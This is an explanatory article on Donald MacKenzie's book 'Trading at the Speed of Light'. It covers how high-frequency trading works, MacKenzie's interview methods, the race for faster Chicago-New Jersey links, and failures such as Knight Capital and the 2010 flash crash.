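# Donald MacKenzie's "Trading at the Speed of Light": high-frequency trading, its machinery and its supervision

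## What does the book study, and how did MacKenzie learn how these traders work?

In high-frequency trading (HFT), a firm trades automatically on its own account, and its profit depends on reacting faster than others. People design and supervise the computer programs, or algorithms, but the programs place the orders. They buy and sell shares, futures, government bonds and currencies, mostly in small amounts and an enormous number of times a day. Observers often estimate that HFT makes up about half of all trading in many of the world's most important markets. The firms can be tiny. Virtu came to handle around a fifth of US share trading with no more than 150 employees.

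Those figures come from the introduction to *Trading at the Speed of Light*, by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh. Princeton University Press published the book in May 2021, and Heires (2021) interviewed him about it that month in *High-Frequency Trading*. It has 304 pages, with seven chapters and an appendix on the research literature. It opens at 50 Broad Street in Manhattan, where Island, an electronic share-trading venue launched in 1996, ran its cheap, fast computers in the basement. Early chapters describe the crowded trading floors that such systems replaced, the fourth covers foreign exchange and government bonds, and the sixth covers how the algorithms affect one another. Throughout, MacKenzie asks who arranged the machinery of markets in this way and who profits from it, an approach he calls material political economy.

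MacKenzie was a prize-winning mathematics student when he took a course in the sociology of science in 1971 that changed his direction, according to Bloomberg Markets' *A Sociologist Shines a Light on Traders, Flash Boys and Online Adtech* (2024). He went on to write about the guidance of nuclear missiles, the mathematical proofs engineers use to check computer systems, and how a formula for pricing options changed the market it described. In 2010 he began interviewing people in automated trading.

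### The order book

Every share on an electronic exchange has an order book, the list of all bids to buy it and offers to sell it that nobody has yet traded against. The exchange's matching engine, a computer system, keeps the list and executes a trade when a bid and an offer meet. The book illustrates this with bids from $29.45 to $29.49 and offers from $29.50 to $29.54, as a review published by the Cato Institute reports. With hypothetical quantities, such an order book might look like this:

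| Bid price | Shares bid for | Offer price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29.49 | 600 | $29.50 | 150 (an offer of 100, then one of 50) |
| $29.48 | 400 | $29.51 | 200 |
| $29.47 | 300 | $29.52 | 300 |
| $29.46 | 200 | $29.53 | 400 |
| $29.45 | 100 | $29.54 | 500 |

Suppose a firm sends in an order to buy 120 shares at $29.50. One of the exchange's order gateways passes it to the matching engine, which finds offers at that price and fills them in order of arrival: all of the 100-share offer, then 20 shares of the 50-share offer behind it. The engine then sends both sides a confirmation. If the firm instead bids $29.49, there is no offer to match, so the engine queues the bid behind the 600 shares already bid for at that price. Either way, the exchange broadcasts the change to everyone who subscribes to its data feed, and each trading firm uses these messages to maintain its own copy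 of the order book. Firms pay to keep their computers in the same building as the matching engine to minimize the delay in receiving data and sending orders.

Traders call the purchase at $29.50 taking, because it removes an order from the book, and the bid at $29.49 making, because it adds one for others to trade against. A market-making firm usually keeps both a bid and an offer in the book at all times. If it buys at $29.49 and sells at $29.50, it earns a cent a share, plus a rebate, a small payment that exchanges make to reward posted orders. MacKenzie (2014), in *Be grateful for drizzle*, an essay for the *London Review of Books*, puts the rebate at around 0.3 cents a share. The firm collects it on both the purchase and the sale, which adds 0.6 cents to the one-cent margin and makes rebates a substantial part of what it earns.

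A firm that takes pays the exchange a fee instead. If it buys at $29.50 and sells immediately at $29.49, it also loses a cent a share. Taking therefore makes sense only when the firm's algorithm finds strong evidence that a larger price move is coming. If the best bid rises to $29.53, the firm can sell for a gain of three cents a share, less its fees.

Makers' orders tend to get executed at the wrong moment. If sellers are working through the queue of bids at $29.49 and no new bids are arriving, the price is probably about to fall, and the bid at the back is executed just as the shares lose value. So makers want a place near the front, and they too need to predict prices.

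One common way to predict price changes is to weigh up the orders in the order book. MacKenzie (2019), in *How Algorithms Interact*, gives the example of an algorithm that counts orders at the best price in full, those one cent away at half, those two cents away at a quarter, and so on. One reason for the discount is that distant orders have traditionally been more likely to be fakes, which their owners mean to cancel before anyone can trade against them. In the table above, the unweighted totals are nearly equal, at 1,600 shares bid for and 1,550 on offer. The weighted totals are about 906 and 406, so the algorithm would predict a price rise. Interviewees told MacKenzie that their real calculations were variations on this idea, often conceptually simple and extremely fast.

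An algorithm can both make and take, but interviewees consistently said that people, teams and sometimes whole firms specialise in one or the other. Astley, in a review also titled *Trading at the Speed of Light*, notes that MacKenzie admits he was slow to see how much this division mattered. It matters most when news makes an order stale, meaning that its price is out of date. Takers then race to trade against the order while its maker races to cancel it.

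### Why a future in Chicago moves first

Much of that news comes from the market in futures, which are standardised contracts whose value follows the price of something else. The future that matters most to share traders is the E-Mini, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched in 1997. It tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading US companies. *Be grateful for drizzle* explains that buyer and seller each keep a deposit, called margin, with the exchange's clearing house, which adjusts the two deposits every night. For each point the index rises, $50 per contract moves from the seller's account to the buyer's. If the index falls by ten points, a buyer of a thousand contracts loses $500,000 to the seller.

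New information about the overall value of US shares almost always affects the price of the E-Mini first and the prices of the shares themselves a fraction of a second later. Traders told MacKenzie this, and financial economists have documented it. He thinks the reason is probably leverage. With the index at 4,000, a single contract gains and loses as much as $200,000 worth of shares would, but the buyer puts up only the margin. Anyone who thinks they know something before others do can make a bigger bet with the same money in Chicago, so they usually trade there first.

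Leverage may not be the only reason that futures lead shares. MacKenzie's informants told him that the dominant currency market is still the one in which banks and funds exchange currencies for immediate delivery, even though Chicago is the main place for trading currency futures. This suggests that where most of the trading takes place also matters. MacKenzie (2018), in *Material Signals*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, traces the lead of futures over shares to a legal cause as well, the division of authority between two federal regulators, one for shares and one for futures.

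*Material Signals* gives a former trader's example, in which the price of the E-Mini suddenly jumps by four of its minimum steps. A taking algorithm in a New Jersey data centre immediately buys whatever it can at the old price of SPY, a fund whose shares track the same index, while making algorithms try to withdraw their offers and post higher ones. Firms therefore spend money on faster links between Chicago and New Jersey.

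### The interviews

MacKenzie interviewed founders and employees of HFT firms, staff of exchanges and clearing houses, dealers and brokers, suppliers of technology and communication links, regulators, lawyers and lobbyists. He did most of the work in Chicago, New York, London and Amsterdam. The publisher's summary gives the total as more than 300 interviews, and the Cato Institute review gives it as 337. Astley also uses the figure 337, but for the number of people interviewed.

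*Material Signals* gives a more detailed breakdown, from when MacKenzie had interviewed 194 people. High-frequency traders accounted for 54 of them, and members or staff of exchanges and other trading venues for another 54. There were 20 dealers and brokers, 18 suppliers, 15 researchers and analysts, 13 people from other kinds of algorithmic trading, 8 manual traders and 8 regulators. Only four traded for institutional investors such as pension and mutual funds, whose large orders HFT firms are accused of exploiting. He therefore had little evidence at that point of what HFT is like for the people on the other side of the trade, and only later interviews weighted heavily towards investors would have changed that.

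There is no list of high-frequency traders from which to draw a random sample, so MacKenzie began with people he had read about in the trade press or met at industry meetings, and asked them to introduce him to others. He told Bloomberg Markets that he mostly approached the heads of firms first, and that HFT is "not actually as secretive as its reputation suggests." He also visited two data centres, attended two industry meetings and a training event on algorithmic trading, and often toured a firm's offices before or after an interview. The book's introduction draws on those tours. One firm played white noise between its trading teams so they could not overhear each other, and another hung white curtains across its trading room. All the HFT firms he visited were in the US or Europe.

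MacKenzie drew on older material for the chapters on the old trading floors. Research on another topic took him to Chicago in 1999 and 2000, when traders there still shouted and signalled to each other in crowded pits. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) combines what he saw and heard then with later interviews. Interviews were almost the only source for the history of how the exchanges automated, because the exchanges have left no public archive of it.

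The University of Edinburgh's *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading*, the official page of MacKenzie's research project, guarantees participants that he will attribute nothing to them or their organisations without explicit permission. Most of them appear in print as pairs of letters. The page also says that the researchers never probed for "secret sauce", the traders' term for the private knowledge that gives a firm its edge. A trader who felt pressed would have ended the conversation. MacKenzie (2016), in *A Material Political Economy*, a history of the early HFT firm Automated Trading Desk, describes using early interviews to learn which techniques were common knowledge in the industry, then asking later interviewees about those in more detail. He had no fixed list of questions.

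### What interviews can and cannot establish

One reason for this approach is that public records of orders and trades do not show who placed them. Except in a few special datasets that exchanges or regulators have opened to economists, researchers have had to infer the presence of HFT from signs such as the volume of messages on an exchange's system. Even a perfect record of trades would not show what an algorithm was reacting to or why its designers had built it that way.

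An episode from *Material Signals* shows how patience could help MacKenzie's research. In October 2011 a young trader, AC, let slip that some firms did not wait for the Chicago exchange to report trades. When MacKenzie asked how they managed this, AC refused to explain: "not only would I lose my job, I might lose my legs too!" The remark became the title of the book's fifth chapter. Two years later the *Wall Street Journal* reported the answer, and AC confirmed it. When a firm's own order in the futures market traded, the exchange often sent that firm its confirmation slightly before the trade appeared in the general data feed. A firm with orders in the futures book could thus learn that prices were moving before everyone else did, and trade shares on that knowledge. In 2013 another interviewee put the head start at one to two milliseconds (thousandths of a second). The episode also shows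 the limits of MacKenzie's method, because AC would not discuss the secret until a newspaper had published it.

MacKenzie could also track change by interviewing the same person again. AG told him in December 2011 that an algorithm could take five microseconds (millionths of a second) to respond, and in October 2016 that it now had to take less than one. But by late 2016 MacKenzie had done 65 interviews with 51 people from HFT firms, so he must have interviewed most of them only once.

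He checked what he heard in several ways. He compared traders' accounts of the data patterns their algorithms use with the accounts of the companies that sell them communication links, who know which data their customers pay to receive quickly. He also read the econometric literature for evidence that a given pattern predicts prices and that HFT firms trade as if they were using it. There is good statistical evidence that changes in futures prices predict changes in share prices, but weaker evidence that HFT firms trade as if they were using this pattern. In one of the main studies, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found HFT firms trading in a way consistent with it, but they did not use data from the Chicago exchange, and MacKenzie calls their evidence indirect.

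The history of Automated Trading Desk is the best documented. David Whitcomb, its co-founder, gave three interviews and let MacKenzie read his private letters to shareholders from the firm's early years. Whitcomb had written frankly about losses in them, and they established the order of events. A second early employee talked for nearly two days and provided a large collection of technical documents. People who had run the venues where the firm traded could confirm parts of the story.

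Few other firms were probably as open, and for those the reader has to rely on MacKenzie's judgement. The book's introduction mentions an interviewee whose "tiny" European firm, he said, accounted for 5 percent of all share trading in India. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because both the man and his firm are anonymous. Anonymity also did little to get interviewees to disclose misconduct. None of those in *How Algorithms Interact* admitted writing an algorithm that placed fake orders, although one Chicago trader said in 2014 that most new orders in the futures market were fake.

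MacKenzie's access to traders also limited what he felt able to write. In a published conversation, Schyfter and MacKenzie's *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (2018), he said that people in finance risk dismissal by talking to a researcher, which creates "tacit moral obligations" towards them. He compared their help to hospitality, and said that one cannot accept it and then denounce the host. For that reason he could not have written a book like *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's 2014 bestseller, which casts high-frequency traders as villains. He still felt free to criticise the race for speed and suggest changes to how markets work, and he thought that many traders would agree with him about the race.

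## How did trading signals get close to the speed of light?

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's matching engine is in Aurora, an outer suburb of Chicago, and Nasdaq's share-trading engine is in Carteret, New Jersey. The shortest path between them over the Earth's surface, the geodesic, is 1,179 km long. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) calculates that light in a vacuum would cover it in 3.93 milliseconds. MacKenzie's book puts this limit at 3.94. Because share prices tend to follow Chicago futures, a firm that receives data from Aurora slightly earlier than its rivals can trade against their stale orders. Between 2010 and 2016, the industry cut the one-way time from more than 7 milliseconds to about 1 percent above the limit.

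### Two fibre routes

At first the data travelled through ordinary fibre-optic cables, and neither the exchanges nor the trading firms controlled the exact route. Getco, a Chicago HFT firm, changed that by joining stretches of existing cable into the fastest path to New Jersey. Traders called it the "gold line" because of the money its users could make. MacKenzie told this story on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down to Nearly the Speed* (2026). He didn't say how fast the gold line was, but Laughlin and colleagues report that in April 2010 the fastest fibre allowed share prices to respond 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago.

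Spread Networks then laid a new cable, drilling under car parks to stay close to the geodesic. It opened in August 2010 with a one-way time of 6.65 milliseconds from a building in downtown Chicago, where the exchange housed traders' computers until January 2012. Aurora is about 60 km further from New Jersey. Press estimates put the cable's cost at about $300 million. Customers who leased unlit fibres had to buy their own equipment to send signals through them.

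The glass in fibre-optic cables has a refractive index of about 1.47, so light takes about 1.47 times as long to pass through it as through a vacuum. A perfectly straight cable along the geodesic would therefore take 3.94 × 1.47 = 5.79 milliseconds. That is the theoretical limit for glass, and real cables are slower because they bend and need equipment that adds delay. The fastest service that Laughlin and colleagues found on Spread's cable took 6.55 milliseconds, even over the shorter downtown route. The Cato Institute's review of the book presents 5.79 milliseconds as a time that glass fibre went on to achieve, which is almost certainly a misreading.

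| Path | Date | One-way time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest fibre before Spread, from downtown Chicago | April 2010 | 7.25–7.95 |
| Spread Networks' fibre, from downtown Chicago | August 2010 | 6.65 |
| Light in glass along the geodesic | Theoretical limit | 5.79 |
| Early microwave networks | 2012 | 4.2–5.2 (estimated) |
| Fastest microwave | 2016 | 3.98 |
| Light in a vacuum along the geodesic | Theoretical limit | 3.94 |

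### Why microwave is faster, and what it costs

In a microsecond, light travels about 200 metres through a fibre-optic cable, while a radio signal travels about 300 metres through air, which slows it by less than a tenth of a percent. Microwave links can also run straighter than cables because they pass over small bodies of water and land where digging is difficult.

AT&T had already connected New York and Chicago with a chain of 34 microwave hops in 1949. The computer scientist Alex Pilosov led the building of the first microwave link for HFT in 2010, according to a lecture by MacKenzie quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Physicality of Technology* (2024). The project had a small budget, and Astley mentions that at one point the antennas sat on a van in the car park of a bowling alley.

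Microwave dishes have to be in sight of one another, so the curvature of the Earth limits the distance between towers. Halfway along a 70 km hop, the ground bulges roughly 75 metres above a straight line between the two ends. The beam also needs some clearance, which makes 70 km about the maximum for towers 100 metres high. A link from Chicago to New Jersey therefore needs around 20 hops, and the radio equipment at each one adds delay. Laughlin and colleagues express the time a link loses, compared with light along the geodesic, as:

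excess delay = (number of hops × delay per hop) + (extra distance ÷ speed of light)

They reconstructed 15 networks from public licence records and assumed a delay of 10 microseconds per hop. Jefferson Microwave's network had 20 hops and was only 9 km longer than the geodesic, so its signals took about 230 microseconds longer than light would take along the geodesic, 200 from the hops and 30 from the extra distance. Thought Transmissions' network had 81 hops and 122 km of extra distance, which added more than 1,200 microseconds. The extra hops also made it more expensive. At $250,000 a hop, the networks cost between $4.5 million and $20 million each to build, and the fastest were near the bottom of that range. Spread had gained its advantage in fibre through spending alone, but a microwave firm could save both time and money by planning its route well.

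Microwave's main drawback is its low capacity. All 15 networks together could carry about 3.4 gigabits per second, while fibre routes carried terabits, or thousands of gigabits. Users have to strip out whatever data their algorithms can do without. MacKenzie reported in his 2014 essay *Be grateful for drizzle* that specialised hardware can do this and compress the rest in a couple of microseconds. Rain weakens the signal, and gales can blow dishes out of alignment and make it unsafe for workers to climb up and fix them. People in the business told him that a good link still works well over 99 percent of the time. Firms also kept their fibre connections.

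For the short distances between data centres within New Jersey, firms also use millimetre waves, which have a higher frequency and carry more data. Heavy rain tends to block them, so Anova Technologies, a Chicago supplier, added lasers. Lasers work badly in fog, but Anova said its tests showed that the two together could be about as reliable as fibre.

### Did the faster links change trading?

A licence only proves that someone had permission to build a link. To see whether traders were using such links, Laughlin and colleagues examined 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. They identified the milliseconds in which the price of the E-Mini future changed, then counted the orders that traders added and removed on Nasdaq for the index fund SPY in the 30 milliseconds before and after each change. In spring 2010 the first reactions came about 7 or 8 milliseconds after the change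 in Chicago, but by August 2012 they came after 3 or 4 milliseconds.

Some reactions came before light could have arrived from Aurora. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that algorithms had started to predict the Chicago price, or that firms were sending orders to both places at prearranged times. The trading data alone therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from faster links and how much from better prediction. Faster links probably explain a good part of it, because the fall in reaction times roughly follows the dates when, according to licence records, networks could have opened.

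They also estimated what the speed was worth. About 15 percent of SPY trades in the period, or 20 billion shares, were extra trading in response to the E-Mini. The E-Mini's minimum price move corresponded to 2.5 cents on an SPY share, which gives a total of about $0.5 billion. Their estimate of the cost of Spread's cable, and of building the microwave networks and running them for five years, was similar, at more than $500 million. The comparison is rough, because it treats the whole price move as profit and leaves out every share except SPY, but it suggests that firms could rationally spend such sums.

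Laughlin and colleagues expected the best links to reach about 4.03 milliseconds, after which further gains might be too expensive. By 2016, according to the book, the fastest link took 3.98 milliseconds. In *Just how fast?*, another *London Review of Books* essay, MacKenzie (2019) counted 17 rival links built between Aurora and New Jersey since 2010, only three of which were still competing. A telecommunications firm called Scientel seemed to be building a fourth, probably for an HFT firm, but he could not confirm this.

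### The field, the tower and the masts

Once the long middle of the route was nearly straight, firms turned to its ends. The Chicago exchange did not let the three surviving competitors put dishes on the roof of the data centre in Aurora. They used towers several hundred metres away instead, and the fibre between the building and the tower added perhaps a microsecond of delay.

In May 2017 Bloomberg published a photograph of two small antennas on a short pole in a field across the road from the data centre. A company affiliated with Jump Trading, a leading HFT firm, had paid $14 million for the field. The antennas could exchange signals with a nearby microwave tower, which reduced the length of fibre from hundreds of metres to tens. Jump's two competitors soon built their own antennas close to the data centre because, in MacKenzie's account, they could not compete without the microsecond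 this saved.

The advantage did not last. When MacKenzie visited in October 2018, a new tower just over 100 metres tall stood inside the data centre's grounds, at least 30 metres closer than any of the antennas outside, though it did not yet have dishes. A signal takes about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel 30 metres through the air, or 150 through fibre, and the fastest trading systems at the time needed only 84 nanoseconds to react to a signal. All three firms would therefore have to rent space on the tower. MacKenzie heard that the cables from the dishes would all be the same length, but he could not find out the price. The data centre's owner, not the exchange, owned the tower.

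The same three firms were competing on Europe's equivalent route, between London and Frankfurt. The geodesic crosses the Kent coast near Richborough, where the sea is too wide for standard towers. In 2016 two microwave companies owned by HFT firms applied to build 300-metre masts there. Dover District Council refused both applications in 2017. As of 2019 all three firms' links crossed the Channel further south, which added about ten microseconds.

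### How a good location earns rent

Economists use "rent" for income from controlling something scarce, beyond what it takes to keep it in use. A tower near the geodesic may cost no more to run than one 50 km away. But a trading firm that uses the distant tower will lose races, so the owner of the near one can charge a large part of what those races are worth.

About a year after Pilosov leased space on the towers, their owners told him that other people wanted to put antennas there too. He offered to explain why if the owners would promise to charge the newcomers "three times what you're charging me", and they agreed. Mike Persico, who built wireless and laser links in New Jersey, told MacKenzie about landlords whose tall buildings stood near the best routes for such links. He compared their luck to finding "a Willy Wonka golden ticket." Both accounts come from the lecture that Conversable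 Economist quotes.

Tower space and radio frequencies quickly became scarce. In 2012 the trading networks used only about 490 of the roughly 19,000 registered towers in the corridor between Chicago and New Jersey. Laughlin and colleagues simulated thousands of routes over existing towers, each shorter than any route yet built, but warned that radio frequencies were filling up. Two years later MacKenzie's contacts told him it was nearly impossible to add dishes along the geodesic. Firms had rented all the space on the best towers. Dishes can also interfere with one another, so a newcomer needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of radio frequencies.

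### Inside the data centre

Dave Cummings, who owned the trading firm Tradebot, realised that trading on Island, in Manhattan, from computers in Kansas City put him at a disadvantage. Firms like his moved their machines into Island's computer room or into another company's offices in the same building. This was the start of what the industry calls co-location.

It is also a source of rent for exchanges and the owners of data centres. In 2014 MacKenzie was told that a rack, a cabinet that holds 30 to 40 computers, cost between $1,500 and $15,000 a month. A large firm might need a whole locked cage, at well over $1 million a year, in each data centre where it traded. He thought most of the world's financial trading probably happened in no more than about 15 data centres, which left firms with few alternatives.

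On Odd Lots, MacKenzie called the early period a "Wild West" and told stories of traders drilling holes through walls to shorten their cables. Exchanges responded with a rule that every firm's cable must be the same length. If a firm's computers are close to the matching engine, the data centre coils up the spare fibre. Ten metres of cable add about 50 nanoseconds, so without the rule a few places on the floor would be worth far more than the rest. In 2014 the Chicago exchange already had equal cables, but some other data centres still charged higher rents for closer positions. By 2026 MacKenzie described the rule as universal among major exchanges.

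An exchange can give all its customers cables of equal length and still sell some of them faster access. McKay Brothers, which owned the fastest microwave link from Aurora in 2014, made a complaint that forced Nasdaq to stop offering faster access to customers who paid more, according to Global Trading's 2025 trade-press article *The need for speed*.

With the cables fixed, firms could still speed up their own machines. Their programmers mostly write in C++, which allows close control of the hardware, but since about 2010 even a well-programmed ordinary computer has been too slow in many markets. Firms now use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. An ordinary processor works through a program instruction by instruction, whereas a firm using an FPGA builds the trading algorithm into the chip's circuits, so an order can go out without involving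 the computer's main processor.

MacKenzie regularly asked his contacts for the shortest time between the arrival of a signal and a trading system's response:

| Year | Fastest reaction | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5,000 nanoseconds (5 microseconds) | MacKenzie's interviews |
| 2018 | 84 nanoseconds | Data from Eurex, Europe's leading futures exchange |
| 2019 | 42 nanoseconds | An interviewee who had heard it about another firm |
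| 2023 | 8 nanoseconds | Eurex data |

The book's figure of 42 nanoseconds is hearsay and deserves the least weight. The two Eurex figures are the best pair to compare, and they show roughly a tenfold improvement in five years. Light travels 2.4 metres in 8 nanoseconds.

Reactions this fast are hard to achieve if a system waits for a whole message to arrive. At ten gigabits per second, a common connection speed, a 100-byte message takes 80 nanoseconds to arrive. Some firms therefore begin sending an order before they have read all the data that might justify it, and abandon the order if the rest of the message doesn't justify it. Vincent Akkermans, a former developer at the trading firm Optiver, described this "speculative triggering" to Global Trading. Eurex allows it within limits, and firms can send unwanted messages to an address that discards them.

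These gains are much smaller than those from the long-distance links. Reaction times have improved by less than 5 microseconds in total since 2011, whereas replacing Spread's cable with the best microwave link saved more than 2,600. A faster chip can therefore win a race for a firm only if its competitors' links are almost equal to its own.

### Shortwave, satellites and hollow-core fibre

Microwave links cannot cross an ocean because there is nowhere to put the towers. In 2019 the important signals from the US to Europe still went through cables on the Atlantic seabed. But Bob Van Valzah, an engineer in the Chicago suburbs, had begun to notice new shortwave antennas on his bike rides. Shortwave signals can bounce off the ionosphere, a layer high in the atmosphere, and come down thousands of kilometres away. They carry very little data, though a trading firm may only need to know whether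 a price in Chicago has risen or fallen. They are also unreliable, since solar flares and even nightfall affect them. MacKenzie expected them to reach London and Frankfurt much of the time, but thought direct transmission to Asia unlikely.

By 2025 shortwave had become valuable enough that Skywave Networks sued Virtu and Jump Trading, accusing them of fraud in their use of experimental shortwave licences. Both firms dispute the accusation. Global Trading lists transatlantic shortwave among the major advances of the past decade, but gives no figures for its transmission times or reliability.

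Satellites looked more speculative. A signal would take at least 200 milliseconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite, more than 30,000 km high, and back down, compared with a few tens of milliseconds through a cable across the Atlantic. A network of a hundred or more satellites in low orbit could be faster than cable, and two experienced builders of trading links told MacKenzie in 2019 that HFT firms might be able to afford one. MacKenzie took the idea seriously because one of the two had led the construction of the first Chicago microwave link. Global Trading's survey of the industry's technology six years later does not mention satellites.

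Hollow-core fibre has a channel of air or another gas where ordinary fibre has glass, so light moves through it at nearly full speed. It could combine the speed of microwave with the capacity of cable, and rain would not affect it. *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, July 2026) reports on a link between data centres by the Hong Kong telecoms company HKT. Its capacity is 3.2 terabits per second, more than 900 times the combined capacity of the 15 microwave networks of 2012. But HKT is promoting the link for AI, and the analysts CRU Group expect high costs and limited production to delay large-scale use for years. A new cable would also need a route as straight as that of the microwave towers, and Spread spent $300 million on that problem.

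### Why the race is slowing

MacKenzie told Odd Lots in March 2026 that the race would never quite finish, because firms can always get closer to the physical limit without reaching it. He could imagine them competing over picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond). But they have to recover their spending from trading profits. Drawing on research by the Chicago economist Eric Budish and colleagues, he estimated that gaps such as the one between futures and shares offer perhaps single-digit billions of dollars in profit, so spending $50 billion on speed would be "dumb". He was fairly certain that this limit on profits was slowing the race, though he offered no measurements.

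The reaction times are consistent with his view. They fell sixtyfold in the seven years to 2018 and about tenfold in the next five, a somewhat slower annual rate. In 2025 David Taylor, head of the HFT supplier Exegy, still put the top firms' reaction time at nine nanoseconds.

MacKenzie has since started a project on how far companies will go in enlarging their AI models when each further improvement costs more than the last. The podcast's hosts, not MacKenzie, compared this to the arms race in trading.

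## What happens when algorithms trade faster than people can supervise them?

People cannot perceive intervals shorter than about a tenth of a second. On Odd Lots, MacKenzie credited the historian Jimena Canales's book *A Tenth of a Second* for this threshold, and said that trading changed from human-centred to machine-centred at around that point. People still decide how much money an automated trading system can risk, and they can switch it off, but they can no longer make the individual trading decisions because an algorithm will have acted first. The fastest systems of 2023, which reacted in 8 nanoseconds, could in principle have reacted 12.5 million times in a tenth of a second. By the time a supervisor notices a mistake, an algorithm may have repeated it thousands of times, so the damage depends heavily on automatic limits set in advance.

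### A race for a stale bid

Suppose a maker in New Jersey has bid for 600 shares at $29.49 when the S&P 500 future falls in Chicago. The shares are now worth $29.47, so the maker's algorithm tries to cancel the stale bid while several takers' algorithms try to trade against it. The matching engine processes messages one at a time. If a taker's order comes first, the taker sells the shares at $29.49 and can buy them back at about $29.47, gaining 2 cents a share, or $12 before fees. The maker loses $12, less a rebate of around $1.80. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades.

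The maker sends one cancellation, but each taker sends its own order. If one maker and four takers were equally fast, the maker would cancel in time in only one race in five. Makers recover these losses from investors by widening the gap between their bids and offers.

Ordinary market data don't show these races, because failed orders never appear in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including the failures, for the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first.

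| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5–10 microseconds (median 46, mean 79) |
| Proportion of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22 percent |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Yearly value, UK shares | About £60 million |
| Yearly value, shares worldwide | About $5 billion (range $2.3–8.4 billion) |

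All the races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day, and takers won about 90 percent of them. The races cost investors only about 50p for every £10,000 traded, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would reduce the cost of trading against posted orders by 17 percent. The worldwide figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks in one market. It may also be too low, because it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

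### Why random delays help slower firms

Jitter, the random variation in delay, sometimes lets a slower firm win. Suppose one firm's order would normally arrive 10 nanoseconds before its rival's, but each order has a random extra delay of up to 100 nanoseconds. The slower firm would then win about 40 percent of the time. If the maximum extra delay were 20 nanoseconds, the slower firm would win 12.5 percent of the time, and if it were 5, the slower firm would never win.

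Traders dislike random delays, known as jitter, and engineers have worked to reduce them. MacKenzie told Heires that jitter "keeps competition alive" and that removing it pushes the market towards a winner-takes-all contest between fewer firms. In the London data, the first message to reach the exchange lost about 4 percent of races because some of the exchange's gateways happened to be slower than others. Aquilina and colleagues did not think this mattered much economically, but they measured only the randomness inside the exchange. Firms' own computers and links add more.

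### The missing risk check

A risk check takes time, because a computer has to examine each order before sending it. In MacKenzie's 2014 essay *Be grateful for drizzle*, a former high-frequency trader describes a firm that had been losing races and had begun "a war on latency". To reduce delays, the firm removed an automated check that would have stopped an algorithm from building up too large a position.

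Not long afterwards, one of the trader's colleagues confused a plus and a minus in a program, which then kept doubling its positions. He took 52 seconds to realise that something was wrong and press the red button, and by then the firm had lost $3 million. His manager calculated that another 20 seconds would have bankrupted the firm, and another 50 or so would have bankrupted its clearing broker, a major Wall Street bank responsible for the firm's debts. These figures are plausible because the losses would have grown exponentially. If the loss had doubled every five seconds, it would have reached $48 million after another 20 seconds and about $3 billion after another 50.

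The story comes from one anonymous source, and the bankruptcies are the manager's estimate. But the firm's incentive is easy to understand. Removing the check saved time on every order, while the danger would arise only rarely and someone else could bear part of the loss.

### Knight Capital

A much larger failure occurred at Knight Capital, a market maker and broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. MacKenzie says in his essay that the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, puts the loss at more than $460 million in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which also explains how it happened.

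Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation.

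When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached that server and activated Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer had its counter, it kept sending small orders long after it had filled the original ones. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

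Staff had several chances to catch the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing soon after the opening. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Staff then guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

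The SEC blamed missing controls and careless installation, not an attempt to save time, and Knight was not racing for stale orders. The case is therefore weak evidence about the speed race. It is better evidence about human supervision, because people knew something was wrong and still could not find the cause quickly enough. An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have stopped the losses much earlier, even if it had taken a full second to act.

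### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in less than half an hour. The official report identified a trigger, although Astley says in his review of the book that investigators could not reach a conclusion. According to CNNMoney (2010), staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, found that a large investor had used an algorithm to sell E-Minis on a day when the European debt crisis had already unsettled the market. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) put the order at 75,000 contracts, worth more than $4 billion, and stressed that there was "no one culprit".

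The algorithm aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. HFT firms were among the first buyers and built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely hold large positions for long, and soon sold about 2,000 of these. The combined selling pushed the future down about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the report. HFT firms then began buying and reselling the same contracts among themselves, which the report called a "hot potato" effect.

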